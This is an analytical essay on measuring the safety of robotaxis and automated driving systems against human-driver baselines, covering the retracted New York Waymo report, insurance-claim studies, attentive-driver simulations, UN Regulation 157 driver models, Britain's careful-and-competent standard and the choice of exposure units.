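Passengers expect a taxi driver to be at least sober and attentive. Several New York groups have argued that robotaxis should have to be safer than professional drivers, because robotaxis would put those drivers out of work. Vital City, a New York policy journal, and the advocacy group Open Plans both accept the argument.

The right baseline depends on how passengers would otherwise have travelled. In *Comparative Safety Performance of Autonomous- and Human Drivers*, Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2023) defended a baseline of private motorists, arguing that these are the people likely to use Waymo instead of driving themselves. Anthony Perez, a Waymo policy manager, told Streetsblog (2026) that the company wants to get people out of their personal cars. Streetsblog replied that Waymo had offered no proof that this was happening. If half of a fleet's trips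 replaced private driving and half replaced taxis, the right baseline for judging the change in harm would be a blend of private motorists and taxi drivers. A city could estimate the proportions by surveying riders.

Data on professional drivers are scarce. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, compared fleets in San Francisco and found that human Uber drivers had 15.5 crashes per million miles over 139 million miles. Waymo's driverless cars had 14 crashes in about a million miles, a rate of 14.1 per million with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 24, so the study could not show whether Waymo's rate differed from Uber's. Cruise's driverless cars crashed about four times as often as Uber's drivers, a statistically clear difference. Because robotaxi operators report more of their minor crashes than people do, the comparison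 probably overstated Waymo's and Cruise's crash rates relative to Uber's.

### The New York report and its retraction

In July 2026 a Hunter College research programme led by the former New York City traffic commissioner Sam Schwartz, in partnership with Open Plans, published a comparison of Waymo's cars with the city's for-hire fleet of taxis, Ubers and Lyfts. Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* reported that Waymo's cars had 67% fewer injury crashes per mile than the for-hire fleet, but 1.5 times as many crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. In the San Francisco Bay Area, Waymo's rate of these serious crashes was more than three times that of the for-hire fleet. The researchers also estimated that New York's for-hire vehicles were 14 times safer than the city's average driver.

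The alarming result came from very few crashes. Waymo had three in 220 million miles (0.014 per million), and the for-hire fleet had 16 in 1.75 billion (0.009 per million). The researchers' confidence interval for the for-hire fleet, 0.005 to 0.015, lies entirely within the one for Waymo, 0.003 to 0.040. They acknowledged that the data could not rule out a comparable rate. Yet they also called Waymo's rate "significantly higher", in a passage that Miller (2026) quotes in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, and news reports repeated the ratio of 1.5.

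One of the three crashes involved an empty Waymo waiting at a red light in San Francisco. According to Miller, a person driving a Tesla at 98 miles per hour hit the line of waiting cars and killed someone in another car, which then bumped the Waymo. In the second fatal crash, a motorcyclist ran into a Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, and another vehicle then struck him. An analyst who removed such crashes would also have to remove the for-hire crashes that were someone else's fault, and the 16 for-hire crashes presumably include some.

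The more damaging criticism, which City Journal credited to Jonathan Nolan, was that the researchers had used two definitions of "serious injury". For all New York vehicles, they applied a severity formula to police records, and that formula includes fractures, concussions and deep cuts. For the for-hire fleet, they used the Taxi and Limousine Commission's count of "critical" injuries, which covers only those that threaten life or are likely to cause lasting disability.

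The mismatch shows in the share of crashes that were fatal. Citywide, 252 of the 3,188 crashes with a death or serious injury were fatal, or about one in 13. In the for-hire fleet, 15 of 16 were fatal. Taken literally, these figures mean that New York's for-hire drivers almost never had a crash that seriously injured someone but killed no one. The claim that they were 14 times safer than average came from the same mismatch, and it was hard to reconcile with the researchers' finding that for-hire drivers had slightly more injury crashes per mile than other drivers.

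City Journal then assumed that for-hire crashes have the same ratio as crashes citywide. That assumption gives about 190 serious crashes instead of 16, and a rate about eight times Waymo's.

This correction may favor Waymo too much. Two of Waymo's three serious crashes were fatal, which would happen by chance only about 2% of the time if the fatal share of its serious crashes matched the citywide share. New York's formula may count injuries that Waymo's definition leaves out. Comparing only fatal crashes avoids the problem of defining a serious injury, and Waymo and the for-hire fleet both have about 0.009 fatal crashes per million miles. But Waymo has had only two, so its true rate could be anywhere from a small fraction of the for-hire rate to nearly four times that rate.

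By August 7 the researchers had retracted the safety analysis. They cited "data discrepancies" between city agencies' records of serious for-hire crashes and the agencies' differing definitions, according to an editor's note on Nessen (2026), *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* Their revised version found that Waymo had 62% fewer injury crashes than the for-hire fleet and 87% fewer that killed or seriously injured someone, as Nessen (2026) reported in *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report*. Schwartz said of the second look that "maybe it's not as bad as we made it sound". The 87% figure is very close to City Journal's factor of eight, so if the researchers made a similar correction, the same doubt applies to their figure.

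The retraction removed the evidence that Waymo is more dangerous than professional drivers, but the reason for comparing the two still stands. Open Plans now calls Waymo's record encouraging in *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, and still wants operators to make this comparison before they can get a licence. That is reasonable in a city where robotaxis would mostly compete with cabs. The group also says that for-hire drivers are safer than everyday ones, but this claim has much less support without the factor of 14. The question is still open, because professional drivers face stricter reporting rules, which could make their injury record look worse than it is.

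Replacing cabs could also change how far vehicles drive. The researchers estimated that Waymo's cars in California travel 1.71 miles for each passenger mile, compared with 1.49 for New York's Ubers and Lyfts. At those rates, a 62% reduction in injury crashes per vehicle mile becomes a reduction of about 56% per passenger mile. City Journal objects that the amount of driving without passengers depends on trip density, and that a fleet in Manhattan would do less of it.

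None of these figures measures Waymo's safety in New York, where it has tested only eight cars, each with a specialist at the wheel. Ethan Teicher, a Waymo spokesman, warned against applying its record in one place to another. His caution also applies to the favourable revised figures, which compare Waymo's crashes in other cities with those of cabs in New York. A better test would compare Waymo with ride-hailing drivers in the cities where both already work. Vital City wants crashes per mile to be reported publicly, with the same severity definitions for everyone and a note of who was at fault.

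### Insurance claims and newer cars

Insurers already decide who was responsible for a crash, because they have to decide who pays. A liability claim seeks compensation from the party responsible for damage or injury, so counting these claims largely leaves out crashes like the one where another car bumped a Waymo at a red light.

Di Lillo and colleagues, half of them at the reinsurer Swiss Re and half at Waymo, built a human baseline from over 600,000 claims and 125 billion miles. They selected cars whose owners lived in the postal areas where Waymo operated. Insurers record how many years they cover a car, so the researchers converted years to miles using government averages. They couldn't remove freeway driving, which Waymo largely avoided, because they couldn't see where each crash happened. Freeways usually have fewer crashes per mile, so including them probably lowered the human rate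 and made the comparison harder for Waymo.

A follow-up in 2024 covered 25.3 million driverless miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports that Waymo had nine property-damage claims and two injury claims. The follow-up also compared Waymo with people driving the latest generation of cars, which have modern driver-assistance features. The expected claims below follow from the published reductions.

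| Baseline | Property claims expected | Reduction (Waymo had 9) | Injury claims expected | Reduction (Waymo had 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All insured drivers | about 75 | 88% | about 25 | 92% |
| Drivers of the latest cars | about 64 | 86% | about 20 | 90% |

Waymo (2024) publicised the comparison with newer cars, which answers the objection that Waymo's advantage comes from newer equipment. The latest cars had roughly 14% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than the average insured car, so newer equipment explains only a small part of the advantage. It may explain even less than those figures suggest, since people who buy new cars may also drive differently. The injury result is imprecise because it rests on two claims against 20 expected, and the true reduction could be anywhere from about 64% to 99%.

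The 2023 study also includes an unusual baseline that has received less attention: Waymo's trained staff, who drove its cars by hand for 14.4 million miles under strict safety guidelines, with the automated system off. They had 34% fewer property claims than ordinary motorists. They also had 45% fewer injury claims, but that difference was not statistically significant. The driverless cars in the later study had 88% fewer property claims than motorists, which would imply about 82% fewer than these professionals. The two studies cover different years and cities, and a test driver isn't under the same pressure as a taxi driver who needs the next fare. Even so, this is probably better evidence about skilled human drivers than anything in the New York dispute.

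Insurers are wary of extending such results to new places. Jang modelled 648 Waymo crashes in four metropolitan areas and calculated how much weight an insurer should give each city's own record relative to the average of all four. The weights ranged from 12% to 46%. For a city with no record, an insurer would have to rely entirely on data from other places.

### Tesla's figures and the supervising driver

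Tesla has long published the distance its cars travel per crash with driver assistance switched on, alongside a figure for the average US driver. The comparison looks similar to Waymo's, but the groups being compared are much less closely matched. Tesla's cars are newer than average, their owners choose when to use the system, and a person is watching the road.

The first two differences can make a system that has no effect on safety appear to reduce crashes. In the invented city, drivers crash 2 times per million miles on freeways and 6 times on ordinary streets, for an average of 4.0. Suppose a driver-assistance system has no effect on safety, and 90% of the miles driven with it are on freeways. The crash rate with the system on would be 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.4. If the owners' newer cars also crash 15% less than average, the rate drops to about 2.0. The company could then announce, with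 accurate data, that drivers using its system crash half as often as the average American.

Separate figures for each type of road would fix part of this. They matter more now that people use these systems in cities. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* describes how Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can handle a whole urban trip while the driver monitors it. Comparing Teslas with the system on to Teslas of the same age driven by hand on the same roads would also account for differences between the cars.

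Matching the human baseline in these ways does not account for the driver supervising the system. When the system makes a mistake and the driver brakes in time, no crash is recorded. Goodall reports that safety drivers testing automated vehicles in California made 159,840 unplanned takeovers in about 3.7 million miles between 2014 and 2018, or one every 23 miles. Most of those takeovers may not have prevented a crash, but a low crash rate under such supervision is weak evidence of how safe the system would be alone.

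Waymo's insurance record suggests the same, but the data are limited. In the 2023 study, its automated cars had 0.17 property claims per million miles with a trained specialist behind the wheel and 0.78 without one. The second figure comes from only three claims, and the confidence intervals overlap. Tesla's first robotaxis in Austin, launched in June 2025, also carried a safety monitor in the passenger seat, and remote staff could watch and intervene. Crash rates from supervised cars measure a person and a machine working together, so a company that plans to remove the person needs separate evidence of how safe the cars are without one.

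## The attentive driver and the careful driver

Crash rates describe large groups of drivers over many miles, so an engineer or a court can't use them to determine whether a good driver would have avoided a particular crash. People use two other human baselines for that. The first is an attentive-driver model, which simulates a person who is unimpaired and always watching the road. The second is the careful and competent driver, the legal standard for automated vehicles in Great Britain, which also covers how someone drives before anything goes wrong. A driver who goes too fast but reacts very well to the resulting danger can meet the first standard and fail the second.

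### How an attentive-driver model works

Researchers begin with a conflict, a situation in which two road users will collide unless one of them brakes or swerves. They use police records, video or sensor data to work out each road user's position and speed. Then they replace the real driver with a simulated one, who carries on for a certain response time before taking evasive action, usually hard braking. In a second simulation, the AI system faces the same conflict. The researchers compare whether the simulated driver and the AI system collided, at what speed, and how likely the impact was to seriously injure someone.

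Response time strongly affects the outcome and is hard to estimate. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* explains that traditional estimates came from experiments in which people responded to a clear signal, such as a brake light. On a real road, it is often unclear when to start timing the response, and people react faster when a situation is urgent. Waymo's model therefore starts timing when events violate the driver's expectations, which the company calls surprise. The simulated driver responds quickly if the car in front suddenly brakes hard, and more slowly if the danger builds gradually. Waymo used naturalistic driving studies to model these response times.

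Waymo calls its simulated driver NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". This driver watches the road ahead through the windshield throughout the conflict and is neither sleepy nor intoxicated. Waymo acknowledges that nobody drives this consistently. NIEON is stricter than Goodall's model driver in that its attention never lapses, but Goodall also required caution, which isn't part of NIEON's definition.

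In 2022 Waymo tested its system against NIEON in reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. The simulated Waymo car took the role of the responder, the road user who has to deal with someone else's sudden mistake. The test covered 16 conflicts. The researchers left out crashes in which another vehicle hit the responder from behind, because the responder could have done little about them.

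| Result in 16 simulated conflicts | Waymo's system | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented | 12 (75%) | 10 (62.5%) |
| Reduction in serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |

Waymo's system prevented only two more collisions than NIEON, so a slightly different set of crashes could have erased the difference. The injury result is more persuasive. Waymo's system left 7% of the original injury risk and NIEON left 16%, and the researchers report that Waymo's system did better on this measure in every simulated event. But Waymo built the car, the model of the human and the simulation, and all the crashes came from one suburban area.

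Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues presented the same study again in April 2026, as *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, at a congress of SAE, the automotive engineers' society. The design and numbers match those of 2022, so the paper formally publishes an old result and adds no evidence about the software that Waymo's cars run now.

NIEON also tests only how a good driver responds once a conflict has begun. *Collision avoidance effectiveness of an automated driving system*, an earlier abstract of the study by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, says that the model "inherits the pre-conflict behaviors" of the system under test. The simulated human therefore enters the conflict at the same position and speed as the AI system, even if that speed was too high.

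This can make a cautious system look worse than it is and a reckless one look better. In earlier simulations of the Chandler crashes, Waymo's system prevented more than half of the potentially avoidable collisions without an urgent manoeuvre, for example by slowing early for a car about to turn across its path. Those cases never became conflicts, so they don't count in Waymo's favour in the comparison with NIEON. A system that drove past a playground at 40 miles per hour would beat NIEON if it braked a fraction of a second faster than a person, because the comparison would also have NIEON driving at 40.

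### The driver models in UN Regulation 157

Regulators have also built simulated drivers. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive the car on motorways in certain conditions. It requires them to reduce risk at least as well as a "competent and careful" human driver could. An annex describes two mathematical models of such a driver, which regulators can consult when deciding whether a crash was preventable. If the model avoids a collision, the automated system should avoid it too. The models cover situations in which a car cuts in ahead, a car ahead moves aside to reveal a slower one, or a car ahead brakes. Both models can brake but not steer.

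The first model follows fixed thresholds. When a car in the next lane moves more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, the simulated driver begins to perceive a cut-in. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds before braking can begin. After this 1.15-second delay, the driver brakes only if the two cars would collide within 2 seconds at their current speeds, and reaches full braking of 7.6 metres per second squared after another 0.6 seconds.

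A fixed delay works badly when the other car moves over quickly. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide drifts sideways at 1 metre per second from the centre of a lane 3.5 metres wide. By the time the model can brake, the car has moved about 1.5 metres and its nearer side is about 0.7 metres over the line. At 2 metres per second it has moved 2.7 metres, and its whole width is already in the model's lane.

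The second model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, predicts where both cars are heading and calculates two scores between 0 and 1. One rises when more defensive driving is needed, and the model responds by braking gently, at up to 4 metres per second squared. The other rises when a crash is imminent, and the model then brakes at up to 6 metres per second squared. "Fuzzy" means that the response grows with the threat instead of switching on at a single threshold.

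The models' developers had tested them on everyday motorway traffic, but apparently nobody had tested them on dangerous events. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tested them on 38 near-crashes from the second Strategic Highway Research Program, a US study that put cameras in volunteers' cars. In each near-crash, a slower car had cut in abruptly and the volunteer had braked to avoid it. The researchers traced the other car's path by hand from the video. They then removed the volunteer's braking and kept the volunteer's car at a constant speed until the model triggered braking. They also ran every event without any braking, which produced 24 collisions.

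| Result in the near-crashes | Model 1 (fixed thresholds) | Model 2 (fuzzy) |
|---|---|---|
| Events in which the model braked | 34 of 38 | 38 of 38 |
| Compared with the real driver | later in 27 of 34 | earlier in 28 of 38 |
| Median difference | 0.5 seconds later | 0.7 seconds earlier |
| Collisions | 3 | 0 |

The first model crashed in 3 of the 24 events that needed a response. In all three, the other car moved across quickly. With so few events, the model's true failure rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 32%. The difference in timing is better established, because it appears across most of the sample and is statistically significant.

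The researchers conclude that the real drivers in their sample probably resemble average or slightly worse drivers. Two thirds of them were under 35, and younger drivers tend to spot hazards less efficiently. Using only near-crashes favoured drivers who managed to avoid a crash, but only three of the 685 events in the original pool were crashes, so leaving those out can't have changed much. The researchers also excluded distracted drivers, but distraction had contributed to only 6.3% of the events. A model that brakes later than these drivers is therefore hard to describe as careful.

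The second model has the opposite problem. It braked more than two seconds before the human in five events, and once it braked for a car that was still two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues think a competent driver would not respond to every small sideways movement. A model that has already slowed for a harmless drift may avoid a later swerve that no person could have avoided. The regulator would then call the crash preventable and hold the automated system to a standard that human drivers can't meet. The first model's error is more dangerous, since a system could match the benchmark and still crash where ordinary people would not.

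Both models represent the same "competent and careful" driver in the same regulation, but they typically start braking more than a second apart. Olleja and colleagues recommend adding a measure of urgency and testing any such model against near-crashes and real crashes before putting it in a regulation.

### Careful and competent drivers in British law

Great Britain has mostly avoided this problem by not writing a driver model into its standard. The standard came from a four-year legal review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which considered three options: an automated vehicle could be as safe as a competent and careful human driver, as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident, or safer overall than the average human driver. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), everyone who responded to the commissions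 agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general but disagreed about which option to choose. In January 2022 the commissions left the choice to ministers. The government of the time proposed the competent and careful driver, which 56% of respondents to its own paper supported and 39% opposed.

The Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. It requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and their use should make British roads safer than they would otherwise be. The second aim concerns total harm and so resembles positive risk balance.

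The department published its draft statement on 17 June 2026. The Act would have allowed a higher standard, but ministers chose equivalence with the careful and competent driver as the minimum. Their main reasons were that nobody has defined a higher standard in a measurable way, and that demanding more than the new international rules require would delay vehicles that could save lives.

Several of the draft's ten principles describe ordinary good driving, such as obeying traffic law, keeping control of the vehicle, predicting hazards, adapting to the road and weather, and behaving predictably. Others require the vehicle to interact safely with emergency services and with the people most at risk in a collision, and to drive itself only within its design limits. The sixth principle requires better road safety "for all", with no disproportionate increase in risk to any group. A fleet that saved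 many drivers but hit more cyclists would therefore have trouble meeting this principle, even if total deaths fell.

The tenth principle, the most specific about human baselines, requires anyone who uses comparisons with human drivers as evidence to use data from comparable places and circumstances. The data must also represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. An average-driver benchmark from Phoenix fails both requirements. The department cites Waymo's American results, including an 85% reduction in serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles, but only as a sign that current systems outperform the average driver. It notes that the results come from one company and may not apply in Britain.

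### Why the draft describes behaviour

Some people asked the department for a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers or performance equal to the safest fraction of them. The department declined, mainly because it has to decide whether to authorise a vehicle before that vehicle has a crash record. British deployments will also be too small at first to produce a useful one. A pilot of 100 cars, each driving 30,000 miles a year, would cover 3 million miles in a year. At the human rate in Waymo's American benchmark, about 0.2 serious-injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would average fewer than one such crash over that distance, so a pilot with none would show almost nothing about whether the cars were safer.

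The department also says that crash risk varies between types of road and that some police forces have had problems recording collisions, which makes local comparisons unreliable. An assessor can observe how a vehicle behaves in simulation, on a test track and on public roads before it carries passengers. The agency that runs Britain's driving tests has already helped adapt its examiners' framework for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for lane keeping systems. It defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to start training as a driving examiner. This definition is much clearer than Britain's and probably stricter.

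The weakness is the inference from behaviour to safety. The department believes that if vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers, the fleet will be as safe as those drivers and the roads will become safer. This is plausible but unproven. A driving test works for people partly because someone who handles one junction well will usually handle a similar one well. Software may fail in ways that no examiner would think to check, and every car in the fleet may fail the same way. Some respondents similarly warned that automated vehicles may vary less than people and so be "consistently wrong in certain scenarios".

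The Act requires ministers to monitor the vehicles and report each year on whether both aims are being met. That will give them some chance to learn from the crash record whether the behavioural test predicted safety correctly.

### Too low or too vague

The department had already asked for views in 2025 and received 80 responses, 65 of them from organisations. Its summary of the responses, *Automated vehicles* (2026), has the same title as the consultation and reports two main criticisms.

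Some respondents thought that matching a good human driver was too low a standard for machines, which don't get tired and can detect things people can't. Some said it implied accepting the current number of deaths on British roads, and others compared cars with trains and aircraft, where the public expects far more. The department replied that a fleet of careful drivers would still be safer than today's traffic. That answers the objection about current deaths, but it doesn't explain why a machine that could do better should only have to do as well as a person. The case for the lower standard is that if a stricter test kept useful vehicles off the road for two years, people would die in crashes that those vehicles would have prevented. Nobody in the consultation has estimated how many people that would be in Britain, so the trade-off remains a judgement.

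Other respondents thought the standard was too vague to apply because "careful and competent" means different things to different people. Some added that case law sets no absolute standard for careless or dangerous driving, so it can't supply one for careful and competent driving. Even a driver's reaction time is open to argument. Respondents said courts treat 1.6 seconds as reasonable, whereas the first model in Regulation 157 allows 1.15 seconds and NIEON has no fixed time.

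The word "average" is also ambiguous, which adds to the confusion. Suppose nine out of ten drivers crash once per million miles and the tenth crashes five times. If they all drive the same distance, the average is 1.4 crashes per million miles, and nine out of ten drivers are better than average. A standard that most people meet on most days can therefore be stricter than the average-driver benchmark. In this example, it would allow 29% fewer crashes per mile.

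### The public workshops

*Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports on six workshops that the Department for Transport commissioned to find out how the public understands the phrase. The 84 participants met in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, with drivers and non-drivers in separate groups. They discussed road safety, questioned experts, sorted driving scenarios and decided what evidence they would trust.

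| Is "careful and competent" a reasonable benchmark? | Before the workshops | After the workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 37.9% | 72.6% |
| Not sure | 44.8% | 16.7% |
| No | 17.2% | 10.7% |

Support nearly doubled, mostly because people who had been unsure decided in favour. But the organisers also showed participants a graph that placed careful and competent driving well above the average driver, and people accepted the benchmark only once they understood it that way. The result shows that people will support a demanding standard, but it is weaker evidence that they would support this one if an assessor set it lower than the graph did. The sample was also small and not representative of the country.

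Participants did not agree on how demanding the phrase is. Some thought it described the top 5% of drivers, and one thought it described half of them. Most of the drivers thought that most British motorists already qualify, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester thought so. The researchers recommend telling the public that the benchmark matches "only the standard of the very best drivers", but the Act contains no such statement. If ministers adopt that description and then authorise vehicles that drive like a sensible motorist, people may reasonably feel misled.

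The workshops support the decision to focus on behaviour. People described good driving as anticipating hazards, choosing a suitable speed and being considerate, and rarely mentioned casualty rates. When asked afterwards which kind of evidence they would trust most, 35 of the 84 participants chose independent certification and 16 chose real-world crash data. Only 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent driver, even though the standard is based on that comparison.

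### After the consultation

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. In its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), ITS UK, an industry association for transport technology, supports the draft as a foundation but calls for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical requirements for evidence. So the complaint about vagueness has persisted after the first draft, and supporters now make it too.

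Members of Parliament debated driverless vehicles on 25 November. Salisbury (2026) reports in *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules* that the transport minister, Justin Madders, confirmed that regulators would keep monitoring the vehicles on the road. The Institute of the Motor Industry complained that the draft safety rules set no competence requirements for the technicians who repair and recalibrate them. This is a gap for a standard based on behaviour, because a car that passed its assessment may behave differently after someone refits a sensor badly.

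The government does not appear to have published its response to the consultation yet. In *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, Lightwood (2026) told Parliament that the final statement would come before it for approval in 2027. The minister had earlier said in a written answer, *Driverless Vehicles* (Lightwood, 2025), that the whole Act should be in operation in the second half of 2027. Until Parliament approves the statement, the careful and competent driver remains a legal aim that is explained only in draft.

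The international rules have moved faster. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN vehicle forum adopted its regulation on automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. A British consultation published a week earlier still described the regulation as a draft. GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle rules, lists it as Regulation 185. The British department expects it to take effect in early 2027.

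Regulation 185 covers far more than the motorway systems in Regulation 157, but it sets the same general standard, a competent and careful driver. A manufacturer must use a safety case to show that its system meets the requirements, and must keep reporting on its vehicles in service. The motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules, but its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) calls them the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology. Approval authorities in many countries will now have to decide what a careful driver would do, and they could easily reach different answers.

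### Judging one crash at a time

Koopman and Widen would put the same question to a court whenever an automated vehicle causes a loss in a crash. The court would ask how an attentive, unimpaired and reasonable human driver would have acted in the same circumstances. If the vehicle did worse than that driver at reducing the risk, its manufacturer would be liable, just as a negligent person would be. Otherwise the manufacturer would owe nothing for the way the vehicle drove.

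This reasonable-driver test has a practical advantage over crash rates because it can be applied to the first crash, without mileage data. Britain's draft principles could support a similar test. The department says the listed behaviours would help ministers judge a collision and decide on a penalty.

Critics object that the test invites hindsight bias. Once people know that a child ran into the road, the danger looks obvious and the right speed looks lower than it did before. The British workshops provide some evidence of this, because participants often assumed that a careful and competent driver would have avoided the road incidents they considered. The researchers warned regulators against expecting vehicles to eliminate all collisions.

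Courts would also apply the test only to failures. If an automated car avoids a hundred crashes that a human driver would have had, but has one that a human would have avoided, only that one goes to court. Koopman and Widen can answer that the law already treats people this way. That is a good reason to use the test for compensation, but a less convincing reason to use it to decide whether a fleet should operate at all, since a fleet that reduces total harm could still lose many individual cases.

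In cases involving human drivers, courts deal with hindsight by asking what the driver could have known at the time. Simulation might make the answer more precise, but it still requires judgement. The two models in Regulation 157 would give different results on whether some near-crashes were avoidable, and each company would have a reason to prefer the model that classed its own car's near-crashes as unavoidable.

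### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026 a driverless Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. Other children, a crossing guard and several more double-parked vehicles were nearby. Waymo said its car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before it hit the child, who stood up and walked to the sidewalk. Federal regulators described the injuries as minor and opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough near a school at that hour.

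Under the average-driver benchmark, this collision counts as one more injury crash for a fleet that hits pedestrians far less often than human drivers do. The fleet's record can't show whether the car should have avoided hitting the child.

Waymo instead compared the car with a fully attentive human driver. It said that, according to its model, such a driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour in the same situation. The car's impact at 6 miles per hour had less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14, so the car did very well by this standard.

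Some simple physics shows how small a difference in timing produces that result. The distance a car needs to slow from one speed to another is

distance = (starting speed² − final speed²) ÷ (2 × braking rate)

If both drivers brake at 7.6 metres per second squared, the rate in the first Regulation 157 model, and braking reaches full strength immediately, slowing from 17 to 14 miles per hour takes 1.2 metres and slowing from 17 to 6 takes 3.3 metres. A car travelling at 17 miles per hour covers the extra 2.1 metres in 0.28 seconds, so the whole advantage over the attentive human could come from braking about a quarter of a second sooner. A person who reacted a fifth of a second later than the attentive model would not have braked before the impact, and many real drivers would have been that slow.

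The analysis so far assumes an approach speed of 17 miles per hour. A careful driver might have approached more slowly, and the same equation shows the effect of a lower speed. The table assumes that the attentive human responds in 0.75 seconds, a figure chosen only for illustration, and that the child stays in the car's path.

| Approach speed of the attentive human | Distance covered before braking | Distance left to brake | Distance needed to stop | Result |
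|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 5.7 m | 1.2 m | 3.8 m | hits the child at 14 mph |
| 12 mph | 4.0 m | 2.9 m | 1.9 m | stops 1 m short |

The choice of 0.75 seconds hardly matters, because the slower human stops in time with any response longer than about 0.3 seconds. On these assumptions, a person with slower reactions than Waymo's car would have avoided the collision by driving 5 miles per hour slower. The comparison with NIEON can't show this, because it assumes the human is driving at the same speed as the car. Waymo's statement about the attentive driver may therefore be correct without answering the regulators' question.

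Under Britain's draft principles, an assessor would ask that question. The principles require a vehicle to predict hazards, adapt to the road and take particular care around children. The car could have detected the double-parked vehicles, the crossing guard and the other children before the child ran out, and its map and clock could have provided the school's location and the time of day. Obeying the speed limit would not be enough, because a careful driver often goes slower.

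The objection about hindsight applies here too. The 12 miles per hour figure depends on knowing where the child appeared, and a child who ran out closer to the car would have been hit even at that speed. An investigator could reduce the problem by asking a group of driving examiners who had not heard about the collision how fast they would pass that school at drop-off time. If most chose 12 or less, the car was driving less carefully than a careful human would. If most chose 17, the car was unlucky and then reacted well. Without such a test the verdict is uncertain, but 17 miles per hour seems too fast for a careful driver passing a line of double-parked cars with children around them.

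## What to divide by: miles, hours, situations or tasks

A claim about how often an AI system fails, unlike a judgment about a single collision such as the one in Santa Monica, needs a measure of exposure to divide by. For robotaxis, that measure is nearly always miles. Miles are a sensible default because agencies already estimate them and a longer drive brings more chances to crash. But dividing by miles treats every mile as equally dangerous, and using another unit can reverse the conclusion about the same fleet.

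### What each unit assumes

Suppose a robotaxi fleet has 3 crashes per million miles and human drivers have 4, so the fleet looks 25% safer. The robotaxis stay off freeways and average 15 miles per hour, while human drivers average 30. Per million hours, the fleet has 45 crashes and human drivers have 120, so the fleet looks 63% safer. But avoiding freeways also turns a 5-mile trip into an 8-mile one. Per million trips, the fleet has 24 crashes and human drivers have 20, so a robotaxi is 20% more likely to crash on the way to the same place.

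| Unit | What it assumes | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Miles | Every mile is equally dangerous | Systems that drive on easy roads or take long routes |
| Hours | Every hour is equally dangerous | Slow systems |
| Trips | Journeys are alike | Services that make short trips |
| Passenger-miles | Only carrying people counts as useful travel | Full vehicles, and not fleets that often drive empty |
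| Population | More travel is no excuse for more harm | Places where people travel little |
| Encounters with a situation | Encounters are equally hard, and someone counts them all | Systems that meet the situation mostly in its easy form |
| Whole tasks | Tasks are alike in length and difficulty | Systems that get short, simple tasks |
| Single steps | Steps matter equally | Systems that split work into many small steps |

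The best unit depends on the decision. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a cab wants the risk per trip, whereas an insurer pricing a fleet can reasonably use miles.

### Deaths per head

A health department may care most about how many residents die on the roads each year:

deaths per head = deaths per mile × miles per head

From 1976 to 2024, US road deaths fell 64% per mile driven but only about 43% per person, because the distance driven per person rose by nearly 60%.

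Cheap robotaxis could have the same effect. A reader of the newsletter Understanding AI argued in a comment that they would make it easier to live far from work, and so increase total driving. If robotaxis were 20% safer per mile than the cars they replaced, 25% more travel would cancel the benefit. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes is probably too large for extra travel to cancel it across a whole city, so the argument matters most for systems that are only slightly safer than people.

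Deaths per head also has a serious defect, because it doesn't count the benefits of travel. If robotaxis let a blind person visit friends alone, the extra miles add a little risk, but most people would still call that an improvement. Judged only by deaths per head, a ban on driving would be better than any robotaxi service. A city should use deaths per head alongside deaths per mile, not on its own.

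### Worse on every road, better overall

Comparing crash rates per mile can mislead even when every figure is accurate. In this invented example, the AI system crashes 11% more often than people on both easy and hard roads.

| | Crashes per million miles, easy roads | Crashes per million miles, hard roads | Share of miles on easy roads | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 1.0 | 5.0 | 90% | 1.4 |
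| Human drivers | 0.9 | 4.5 | 50% | 2.7 |

The overall rates are weighted averages:

AI system: 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 5.0 = 1.4

Human drivers: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 4.5 = 2.7

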